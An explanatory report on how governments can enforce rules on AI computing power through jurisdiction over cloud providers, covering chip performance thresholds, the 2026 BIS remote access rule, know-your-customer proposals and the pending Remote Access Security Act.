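# Jurisdiction over cloud providers as a means of enforcing rules on AI computing power

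## Cloud providers, AI chips and the governments with authority over them

Cloud providers rent out computers over the internet. Training an advanced AI system and serving it to users takes thousands of specialised chips, and many AI developers rent these chips because a large enough data centre is so expensive to build. They are renting computing power, or compute, which is measured in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. The largest cloud providers are called hyperscalers. Three American providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, lead the market, followed by the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent.

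A government with legal authority over a cloud provider can order it to identify its customers, report how they use its machines, or cut them off, even if the machines are in another country. US export controls, which govern what goods and technology may go abroad and who may receive them, now extend to foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. The European Commission presents data centres and clouds in Europe as essential to European sovereignty.

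### From the chip to the customer's account

AI chips, or accelerators, do large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the best known. Several accelerators sit in a server, a complete computer with its own memory and storage. Fast network links join servers into a cluster, and a data centre houses the clusters and supplies electricity and cooling.

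A customer sees almost none of this. It opens an account, picks a region (a group of large, interconnected data centres), chooses a type and number of machines, and installs its own software from wherever its engineers are. This arrangement is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and a job run on the machines, such as training a model, is called a workload. Much of this renting has to cross borders because most countries have no region with the right chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Oxford researchers counted 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in only 33 countries, had AI accelerators.

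Several companies can stand between a chip and the customer using it. In a hypothetical case, a software firm registered in Malaysia, with a parent company headquartered in Shanghai, wants to use 1,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It signs a contract with a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which buys the capacity from a cloud company in Singapore. The cloud company operates the servers, a leasing fund owns them, and a Malaysian property company owns the data center near Johor Bahru that houses them. Nvidia designed the chips in California, and TSMC made them in Taiwan.

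Control over the 1,000 chips is divided among the companies in this chain. The property company could cut the electricity, but it does not know who the end customer is. The reseller has the customer's name and bank details but no control over the machines. Only the Singapore company can close one account without shutting down the others, and it may have only the reseller's name for that account.

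In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that 537 of them involved a company or government from another country as operator, owner, funder or hardware supplier.

### Measuring compute

One of the two main units used in rules about compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

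Total processing performance, or TPP, is a measure of how fast a chip is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, set out the current formula in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length compensates for this. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. That is the threshold for the strictest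 category of controlled chip, although a chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the same category if it has enough speed per square millimetre of silicon.

The H100's advertised speed at 16 bits is 1,979 trillion operations a second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips over zeros. BIS counts speed without sparsity, and the advertised values are then halved, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a technical page for users of the university's cluster. Half of 1,979 is 989.5, and multiplying that by 16 gives a score of 15,832. The advertised 8-bit figure of 3,958 gives the same score, since half of it is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832. One H100 therefore has more than three times the threshold score.

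A customer can exceed a threshold for combined chip performance yet take years to reach one for total computation. The 1,000 chips near Johor Bahru have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million. A new US rule on renting to Chinese companies begins to apply at 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At 16 bits and full speed, the same chips perform about 8.5 × 10²² FLOP a day, so they would need about 1,170 days, or more than three years, to reach the Biden order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In practice they would need longer, because no real workload keeps every chip at its peak.

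### The grounds on which a state claims authority

International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory or has substantial effects there, and what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. Richardson and colleagues use the term "jurisdictional hooks" for legal grounds on which a government can claim authority over a matter that would otherwise lie outside it. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines where data centres are and the nationalities of the companies that own them and of those that supply the chips. It finds that a country can look sovereign by one of these tests and dependent by another. The customer's nationality is another ground for jurisdiction. In the invented case, these grounds give four governments a claim.

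Malaysia has the clearest claim to jurisdiction because the building, the cables and the technicians are on its soil. A Malaysian court can order the data center's owner to switch the servers off, whatever the nationality of everyone else involved. The court may have more trouble finding out what the servers are doing if their administrators are in Singapore.

Singapore has authority over the provider, so its courts can order the directors to produce contracts and payment records, and can punish them if they refuse. The servers' location across the border matters little, because the company runs them from its Singapore office. The CLOUD Act, the 2018 US law on data that providers hold abroad, works on the same principle.

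The United States has no jurisdiction over the building or the provider, but it can regulate the cluster through its chips. Under its foreign direct product rule, US export law covers certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology or software. An H100 from Taiwan is therefore subject to US rules on its way to Malaysia and after it arrives, even if its owner changes. This authority extends very far, since the GPUs were US-designed in every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could identify them.

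How the United States uses that claim depends on the customer's parent company. Since November 2023 BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that this applies to subsidiaries in other countries too, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The rule therefore treats the Malaysian software firm as Chinese.

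The firm, however, receives no chips and only uses them remotely. For remote use, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, responsible for obtaining the licence. The United States uses the parent's Shanghai address to classify users of goods it already claims to govern, without claiming to govern the parent itself. China does claim to govern the parent, as a Chinese national, and Richardson and colleagues count both China and the United States among the countries whose laws compel their companies to hand over data wherever it is.

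A government may claim jurisdiction over a cloud provider and still be unable to enforce it. Richardson and colleagues say that actual control depends on the government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The hypothetical case illustrates this. US inspectors have no power to enter the data hall near Johor Bahru. If the Singapore company ignores the licence requirement, the United States can pursue any assets the company has in America and stop it from buying more chips. Those penalties will worry a company that plans to keep buying from Nvidia, but they will have little effect on one that plans to close next month.

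If AWS were the operator instead of the Singapore company, the operator's executives, bank accounts and many of its engineers would be within reach of a US court, and a US authority with the right statute could have a customer's cloud account closed the same day. Malaysia would still have the same authority over the building, so AWS might have to obey both governments.

### Why regulators turn to providers

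Governments have long had private companies do part of their regulatory work. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. Telephone companies in some countries must retain records of their customers' activity. Banks must keep records, act against illicit payments, and verify who their customers are and who owns or controls them. This last duty is called know-your-customer (KYC). In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, and separately Microsoft's Brad Smith, proposed extending it to companies that rent out large amounts of compute.

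*Governing Through the Cloud*, published by Heim, Fist and colleagues in March 2024, was the first full statement of the wider idea. It started from the problem that the Biden order and the EU's AI Act required developers to report on their most powerful models but gave the authorities few practical ways to check whether the reports were true or complete.

Cloud providers seemed like the place to check, partly because there are far fewer of them than banks and each serves many AI companies. They also sort their customers by size in the ordinary course of business. A customer that rents tens of thousands of accelerators may be building a frontier model (one at or beyond the level of today's best), and nearly everybody else can be left alone. An authority can also count chips and deny people access to them, which it can hardly do with an algorithm. An export ban on chips is a blunt measure,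 but a provider can refuse a single customer or slow a single job while someone investigates.

Heim and colleagues gave providers four roles and judged how far the technology of early 2024 would support each.

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects models, training data and other secrets against theft and attack | Good enough against opportunists, too weak against state-backed hackers |
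| Keeping records | Stores high-level information on who used how much compute | High, since providers already do this for billing |
| Verifying | Checks who customers are and whether their account of a workload is true | Likely for identity, for the type of a large workload and for the compute it used; out of reach for details of code or data unless the provider looks inside |
| Enforcing | Restricts or ends a customer's access | High for a whole account, out of reach for one particular model unless the provider looks inside |

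Much of the argument rests on a comparison with banks, which keep basic records on all customers and investigate the risky ones more closely. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on a company's real owners, and may hold up a payment while they ask what the money is for. Heim and colleagues want oversight of compute to increase with risk in the same way, with spot checks for less risky activity and continuous monitoring for the riskiest. They also warn that an AI developer could spread its work over several providers to stay under a reporting threshold, just as criminals break large payments into small ones.

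The comparison with anti-money-laundering rules is weak where the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have had close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the company that ought to report a violation may profit from it. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. A larger difference is that anti-money-laundering standards are internationally coordinated, while the compute proposal had no such system to build on, so a customer turned away by one country's providers could try another's. Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential, and they say they did not work out the legal side of their scheme.

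The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already relies on intermediaries in a similar way. In its January 2026 Federal Register rule on licences for certain chip exports, BIS expects the company that receives the chips to run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use. The licence applicant must also list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is located in one of them.

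### Disclosure, monitoring and suspension

Authority over a cloud provider can mean the power to obtain data from it, to make it monitor its customers, or to make it stop serving them. People writing about "control" of the cloud often conflate these powers, although a government may have the legal right or technical means to exercise one but not the others.

Disclosure means handing over something the provider already has. A Singapore court might demand the cloud company's invoices for the reseller's account over the past six months. The order covers only existing records and ends once the company delivers them. Disclosure yields little if the customer has encrypted its files and kept the keys. In the scheme of Heim and colleagues, a provider would keep records but could often hold them privately, releasing them only when existing law requires it, for example through a warrant.

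Monitoring requires the provider to gather information about events as they happen. The court or a regulator might order the company to report whenever the 1,000 H100s start what looks like a large training run. Somebody then has to decide what such a run looks like from outside, collect the measurements and deal with false alarms. A law that entitles a government to stored records does not by itself entitle it to require this monitoring.

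A provider can suspend an account without understanding the workload or being able to read the account's contents. It does have to know which account to suspend, and the reseller in Kuala Lumpur makes this difficult, because suspending the reseller would also cut off its innocent customers. Heim and colleagues separate verification from enforcement because the grounds for a suspension order may come from outside the provider, such as from an intelligence agency, and because a violation that a provider discovers may call for a milder response than a shutdown.

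The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman make a similar distinction in their work on global financial and information networks. Whoever sits at the hub of such a network can observe what flows through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies both ideas to cloud providers and to SWIFT, the messaging system between banks. For legal purposes, the panopticon effect needs to be divided further into disclosure and monitoring. The CLOUD Act, for instance, covers obtaining data and contains no power to close a customer's account.

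US companies operate about half, by investment value, of the foreign data-centre projects that Richardson and colleagues catalogued, so an order from the US government to a few companies could in principle take effect in many countries. Those countries and the companies' customers know this, and they can look for providers that the US government cannot command, or for services built so that the provider can neither read the data nor switch the service off. The reach of the US cloud companies may therefore make remote enforcement possible, undermine it, or do both.

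## How US export controls came to cover rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company needed a US licence to buy an H100 but could generally rent one without a licence, in a data centre in Singapore or even Virginia. BIS, the US export-control agency, closed part of this gap on 19 November 2026 with its remote access rule. The rule makes the licence for the chips depend on whom the data centre serves, and does not regulate the rental contract itself.

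### Why renting did not count as exporting

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, control the export of items from the United States, their re-export from one foreign country to another, and their in-country transfer, which is a change of user or use within one foreign country. For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) read the rules to mean that a customer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Singapore causes none of these, because the chip stays in place and only data crosses the border.

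BIS set out that reading in advisory opinions, its written answers to companies' questions about how the rules apply to them. In January 2009 it concluded that supplying computing capacity through a grid or a cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer remained responsible for what it did with the results. If an engineer designs a controlled aircraft part on a rented cluster and sends the drawings abroad, the exporter is the engineer, not the cloud company.

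Two later opinions built on this one, according to *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a guide for cloud companies by the law firm Latham & Watkins. In 2011 BIS decided that a provider needs no export licence for foreign IT staff who can see controlled data on its network, because the provider is not the exporter of that data. In 2014 it decided that a company that lets foreigners run a program on its servers does not export the program, provided they cannot download it.

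Under a 2016 rule, a cloud customer may store controlled technical data on a foreign server without this counting as an export if the data is unclassified, encrypted end to end and stored outside the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5. An export occurs when someone abroad receives the key or another means of access. In each of these cases, BIS looked at whether someone obtained an item or information, and using a computer remotely did not count as obtaining either.

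These answers were fact-specific, and Latham & Watkins point out that BIS never meant them as a full set of rules for the cloud. They became far more important in 2022, when BIS began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. AI developers need to use the chips but don't need to own them, and operators in Southeast Asia and the Middle East built businesses renting out GPUs that nobody could have shipped to the same customers without a licence. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, describes the practice as generally lawful, with exceptions. For instance, remote access to controlled technology can itself be an export, and Americans may need a licence to support certain activities.

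*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that China may be gaining remote access to the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips. That would raise China's total supply of advanced AI compute in 2026 by about 60 per cent.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the guidance on subsidiaries

The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in its last days. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, but eased this requirement through exceptions and an approval scheme for trusted data centres. It also put export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, the numbers a model learns in training and that anyone would need to run a copy.

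An exception for small orders let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, according to an earlier Wiley alert, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. That is about 1,700 H100s. Companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country could not use the exception.

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would replace the rule, and the remote access rule has now formally rescinded most of it. But BIS kept the part that applies the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination, as Morrison Foerster notes, and this matters a great deal for rented chips.

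When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement in May 2025, exporters wondered whether the 2023 requirement, which covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, had lapsed too, because the rule had put both in the same section of the regulations. BIS said in guidance in May 2026 that it had not. According to Crowell & Moring, the non-enforcement policy covered only sales that involved no company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. In the same guidance, BIS told bona fide data-centre operators whose activities complied with the EAR that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips.

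The guidance applied to transfers of chips, so the Malaysian software firm with the Shanghai parent could still rent the 1,000 H100s near Johor Bahru from the Singapore company.

### The remote access rule, step by step

BIS released the remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Because it is an interim final rule, companies must comply with it while BIS is still collecting comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual prior consultation.

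The central provision is a new section of the EAR, 15 C.F.R. 744.24. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips, or servers that contain them, when the sender has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will supply a significant volume of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule depends on where the customer is based, although Johnson describes it as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries. A data centre in Norway falls under the rule if it rents enough chips to a company from Shanghai.

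The EAR define **knowledge** broadly. A company has knowledge of a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true or will become true, and BIS can infer this awareness if the company deliberately avoids finding out. If a server maker ships 1,000 H100s to the Singapore company after reading in the trade press that they are for the Shanghai group, it has knowledge, even if only a reseller appears on the order form. It does not have knowledge if it honestly expects the customers to be Malaysian banks. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers' direct and indirect owners, which makes it hard for them to claim ignorance.

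The rule covers indirect as well as direct access, so it still applies to the arrangement, although the reseller in Kuala Lumpur makes the facts harder to find.

A volume of compute is significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the individual chips' scores. The operator must add up the chips in a single data centre or across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Two data centres with 500 H100s each score about 7.9 million apiece, so they exceed the threshold only if they work as one system, with a combined score of 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the machines that serve these customers from the rest.

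It is less clear whose use counts toward the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the control in one passage as covering compute for "an entity" with such a headquarters and in others as covering compute for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese groups each rented 500 H100s in the same hall, they would put the hall over the threshold if counted together but leave it well below if counted separately. Morrison Foerster lists the method of aggregation among the points industry should consider commenting on.

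**Later changes of use.** A data centre can acquire Chinese customers long after its chips arrive. Suppose the Singapore company bought its 1,000 H100s in 2024 for a Malaysian bank, the bank leaves in 2027, and the Shanghai group's subsidiary wants to take over the machines. The chips stay in place, but a new use within the same foreign country can be an in-country transfer, and BIS applies the licence requirement to this change. Whoever makes the transfer needs the licence, even if it had no part in the original export. This provision is the closest the rule comes to a control on renting, and it gives BIS jurisdiction over a foreign company that has never signed a contract with an American one.

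US export law often exempts a foreign-made product if US-origin parts make up only a small share of its value, known as the *de minimis* level. The remote access rule has no such exemption, so an operator cannot avoid it by buying servers that contain controlled chips but were assembled in a third country.

**The 90-day deadline.** Some data centre operators were already renting more than 12 million TPP to such customers before the rule appeared. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026 (by 17 February 2027) or "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose this threat because an operator that merely continues an old service makes no new export and arguably no new transfer, which leaves BIS less to accuse it of. BIS can still block the operator's next order of chips. A separate 30-day grace period protects certain shipments already in transit.

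The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products an online shop shows or which posts appear on social media. BIS reasons that these functions do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to a company such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It also makes the rule harder to apply, because the GPUs that rank videos can also train language models. For most customers, an operator can tell whether it needs a licence by checking ownership and counting chips, but to rely on this exemption it must also know what the customer is using the chips for.

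BIS will review license applications case by case, with no stated presumption for or against approval. BIS is stricter when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary wants to own the chips. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register kept a presumption of denial for exports to companies outside D:5 countries and Macau whose headquarters or parents are inside them. The same rule allowed case-by-case review, under certain conditions, for some chips exported from the United States to China itself, such as Nvidia's H200. BIS has thus been more open to a Shanghai group renting chips in Malaysia, or buying some kinds for use in China, than to the group's Malaysian subsidiary buying them.

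### What fits under 12 million TPP

An H100 scores 15,832, so an operator can give the relevant customers 757 H100s without a licence, and the 758th takes the total over the threshold of 12 million. Nvidia's newer GB200 combines two GPUs with an ordinary processor. Each of these GPUs performs about 5,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, without counting sparsity, which gives a score of 40,000, so exactly 300 of them reach 12 million. Nvidia sells these GPUs in racks of 72, so four racks stay below the threshold and a fifth exceeds it.

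The leading AI companies have clusters of many tens of thousands of chips, but 757 chips are enough to train a serious model. In its technical report of December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek said that training DeepSeek-V3, then among the best open models, took 2.788 million chip-hours. It used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same speed of arithmetic. That is about 57 days of training on DeepSeek's cluster. The same number of chip-hours would take about 153 days on 757 chips.

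This comparison makes the small cluster look more capable than it is in one respect, because DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. A developer with only 757 chips would have to do that work on them too, or find more chips. The original cluster of 2,048 chips, at 32.4 million TPP, would have needed a licence under the new rule.

The threshold is an obstacle to larger runs. At 16-bit precision and full theoretical speed, 757 H100s need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount at which the Biden executive order required developers to report. Few companies would start a run that long, because its design would be obsolete well before it finished. A developer trying to keep up with the frontier needs many times more chips in one place, and it can no longer rent that many abroad without a licence unless the operator ignores the rule or does not know who the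 customer is.

BIS states that it wants to keep these companies from the computing power needed for "training or running" advanced models, but the threshold does much less to restrict running existing models than training new ones. It limits the speed of the chips but not how long a customer keeps them, so 757 H100s can serve users or run software agents continuously for years. TPP also measures only arithmetic speed, while memory speed often determines how fast a chip can serve a language model. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and considerably faster memory, so a customer can switch to the better chip without raising its total TPP.

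A company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Each operator would stay below the threshold and might not know about the others. This works for jobs that divide easily, such as serving many separate users, but badly for a single training run, in which chips must constantly exchange results over fast links. Linking the sites would also mean that their chips were counted together.

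Splitting rentals across sites also works poorly at the scale that worries US officials. At 757 H100s a site, renting 670,000 would take about 885 sites, if BIS counts all the relevant customers in a data centre together. Richardson and colleagues found only 775 data-centre projects of any kind in the countries they catalogued outside the United States. The threshold can therefore greatly reduce the total that Chinese companies rent abroad while leaving a determined developer with enough chips for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size.

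### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries, meaning that chips sent there may end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements, among other measures.

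Chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the transactions are reported. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the American companies themselves report monthly, while Morrison Foerster wrote that the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips.

The exemption covers only the licence requirement for the five countries. If AWS expands in Malaysia, it can bring in H100s without a country licence, but it needs a licence under section 744.24 before it rents 1,000 of them to the Shanghai group's subsidiary. A Singaporean competitor needs a licence for the chips even if all its customers are local hospitals. This difference would probably give American hyperscalers an advantage in the region's new data centres. That would suit a government that wants to enforce rules through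 cloud providers, because companies with executives and bank accounts in America would hold more of the chips. The advantage would also give the five governments a reason to resent the arrangement.

The country requirement covers some rentals that fall below the threshold. A Singapore company that plans to rent 750 H100s in Malaysia to the Shanghai group's subsidiary stays below 12 million TPP, but it must still ask BIS for permission to bring in new chips, and BIS can ask what they are for. An operator whose chips are already in the country can rent them out below the threshold without triggering this requirement, because it imports nothing new.

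### Servers inside the United States

BIS refers to "overseas" and "foreign" data centres when it explains the purpose of the rule, but to data centres "wherever located" when it sets out the licence requirement. The second phrase might seem to include a data centre in Virginia.

On the better reading, renting a chip in a US data centre to a Chinese company does not require a licence, because a licence is necessary only for an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer. Nvidia exports nothing when it sells a chip from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Virginia is not a re-export, which goes from one foreign country to another, or an in-country transfer, which takes place within a foreign country. When the Virginia operator later rents the chip to a company from Shanghai, the chip has still not left the United States. "Wherever located" then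 means anywhere a chip can reach through one of these three kinds of transaction.

It is odd that a rule about American technology requires no licence for renting chips in a Virginia data centre, where the US government has its fullest authority and can send inspectors and obtain a court order within hours. Other laws still apply there, including sanctions and the restrictions on Americans who support certain military activities. But a company that simply wants to rent 5,000 H100s lawfully would do better to ask in Virginia than in Johor Bahru, if an American provider will accept it as a customer.

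The table shows how the two licence requirements apply to new chips in several versions of the hypothetical case. The "Shanghai-owned firm" is the Malaysian software company whose parent is in Shanghai.

| Chips, operator and place | Customer | Licence because of the customer? | Licence because of the country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s, Singapore company in Malaysia | Shanghai-owned firm | Yes, at 15.8 million TPP | Yes |
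| 750 H100s, Singapore company in Malaysia | Shanghai-owned firm | No, at 11.9 million TPP | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s, AWS in Malaysia | Shanghai-owned firm | Yes | No, with reporting |
| 1,000 H100s, AWS in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No | No, with reporting |
| 1,000 H100s, German company in Germany | Shanghai-owned firm | Yes | No |
| 1,000 H100s, AWS in Virginia | Shanghai-owned firm | No | No |

### The dispute over earlier rentals

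The BIS rule controls a chip's export and end use, and it covers renting only as one kind of end use. BIS has not declared that computing capacity is an item or that selling it is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule does not entirely overturn the old advisory opinions, though it considerably narrows what they left uncontrolled.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The legal risk to operators that rented chips to Chinese companies before November 2026 depends on what those existing controls already covered. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those earlier deployments.

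An official who wanted to call some of these leases unlawful could start from the 2023 requirement, which covers chips destined for a company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is. If an operator built a data hall for a single Chinese tenant, ordered the chips to the tenant's specification and gave it sole use of them for years, the official could argue that the chips were destined for the tenant all along and that the lease was a formality.

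The operators have the stronger case on ordinary renting. BIS had advised since 2009 that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. In its May 2026 guidance, it said that bona fide operators complying with the regulations could continue for the time being. Wiley and Freshfields say the law generally permitted remote access before the rule. Even Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican who wants Congress to tighten controls, said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" for such access.

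The question has practical consequences before February 2027. An operator that applies for a licence to continue an existing service has to tell BIS about it. If BIS considers the earlier rental a violation, the application may serve as an admission. An operator that continues above the threshold without telling BIS risks losing its supply of chips. The courts may not settle the matter soon, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal rules.

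Another complaint is that bodies outside the Commerce Department wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's staff for foreign and defence policy, with ordering and drafting it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan.

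The rule's unusual authorship does not make it invalid, since BIS issued it under powers the President had delegated to the Commerce Department, but it may make the rule harder to apply. BIS's licensing officers have to decide what counts as a linked data centre, whose chips count toward the total and when a recommender system is commercial, and companies will ask them for guidance on wording drafted by officials outside BIS. BIS also issued the rule in a hurry and under political pressure, days after the head of Nvidia resigned and while US officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company they suspect of passing Nvidia chips on to China.

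### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove the doubt about BIS's authority over rented chips by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The Export Control Reform Act lets the President control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and the bill would add remote access to that list. BIS could then require a licence to use a chip over a network, even if nobody had moved the chip or changed its purpose.

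The House of Representatives passed a first version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025 as H.R. 2683, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in the Senate in December 2025. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the Senate had not voted on it by the end of July 2026. At that time, Freshfields gave the act a meaningful chance of passing, alone or as part of the annual defence bill.

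The House version covers a foreign person's remote access, over the internet or another network, to any item under US jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Every item inside the United States is under US jurisdiction, so the bill would extend to the servers in Virginia. The bill doesn't set a threshold or name any chips. BIS would have to do that in regulations, and until then nothing would change for cloud providers.

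The Senate version is narrower in three respects, as IAPS explain. It applies only to items on the Commerce Control List, the part of the EAR that names specific controlled goods and technologies. It is limited to users connected with China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. And it covers only infrastructure as a service. IAPS object to this last limit because a developer can also train a model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines and supplies ready-made training tools. A Chinese company that could not rent bare servers might buy the same computing power through such a platform. IAPS recommend adding these platforms to the bill.

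The House text appears to go further and cover finished software that people use online. That would include AI models, most of which people use through a website or a programming interface.

In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary tried to use existing powers to control AI models. A letter to the AI company Anthropic required a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or release them to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls meant for military and intelligence users and referred to sending or taking a model out of the country. It did not make clear whether a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server receives an export. Anthropic shut off all access to the models until 1 July. IAPS doubt that existing law covers such remote use. They argue that if Congress extends the act to software, it should specify what BIS may control, so that the government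 relies less on powers that fit AI models poorly.

The House bill would also cover access through negligence, a lower standard than the "knowledge" that section 744.24 requires. If Congress adopts that standard and BIS applies it to providers, a cloud company could break the law by renting to a customer after carelessly failing to discover that the customer's parent company is in Shanghai.

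## Identifying the customer behind a cloud account

Whether the Singapore company needs a licence to serve the Malaysian software firm depends on the firm's parent company in Shanghai, but an ordinary cloud account does not record who a customer's parent company is. In 2021, commenters told BIS that American providers collected no uniform set of data from new customers, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. A customer can supply both without revealing who owns it.

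Know-your-customer checks are meant to fill this gap. The most detailed US government plan for applying them to cloud computing is a rule that BIS proposed in January 2024 and apparently never finalized. The duties now in force come from chip licences and cover different companies.

### The 2024 proposal and its two executive orders

The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), began as a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers to steal trade secrets, spy and attack critical infrastructure, and who moved to new accounts before investigators caught up. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not track their customers' identities, so a court order served on the American provider might yield little more than the reseller's name.

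President Trump's Executive Order 13984 of 19 January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records on them. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, providers would also have to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers too.

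Both orders draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the President broad power over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The government based its claim to authority on the provider's nationality, so AWS would have had to comply, while the Singapore company would have had no duties unless it resold an American provider's capacity.

BIS took comments until 29 April 2024 but did not issue a final rule before Biden left office, and it does not appear to have issued one since. Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports and the explicit duty concerning foreign resellers. The revocation did not affect Trump's own Order 13984, so the Commerce Department could still finish the rules on identity checks. That order also mentions documents for a "lessee or sub-lessee", which might support some checks on resellers'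 customers.

### From the sign-up form to the owner

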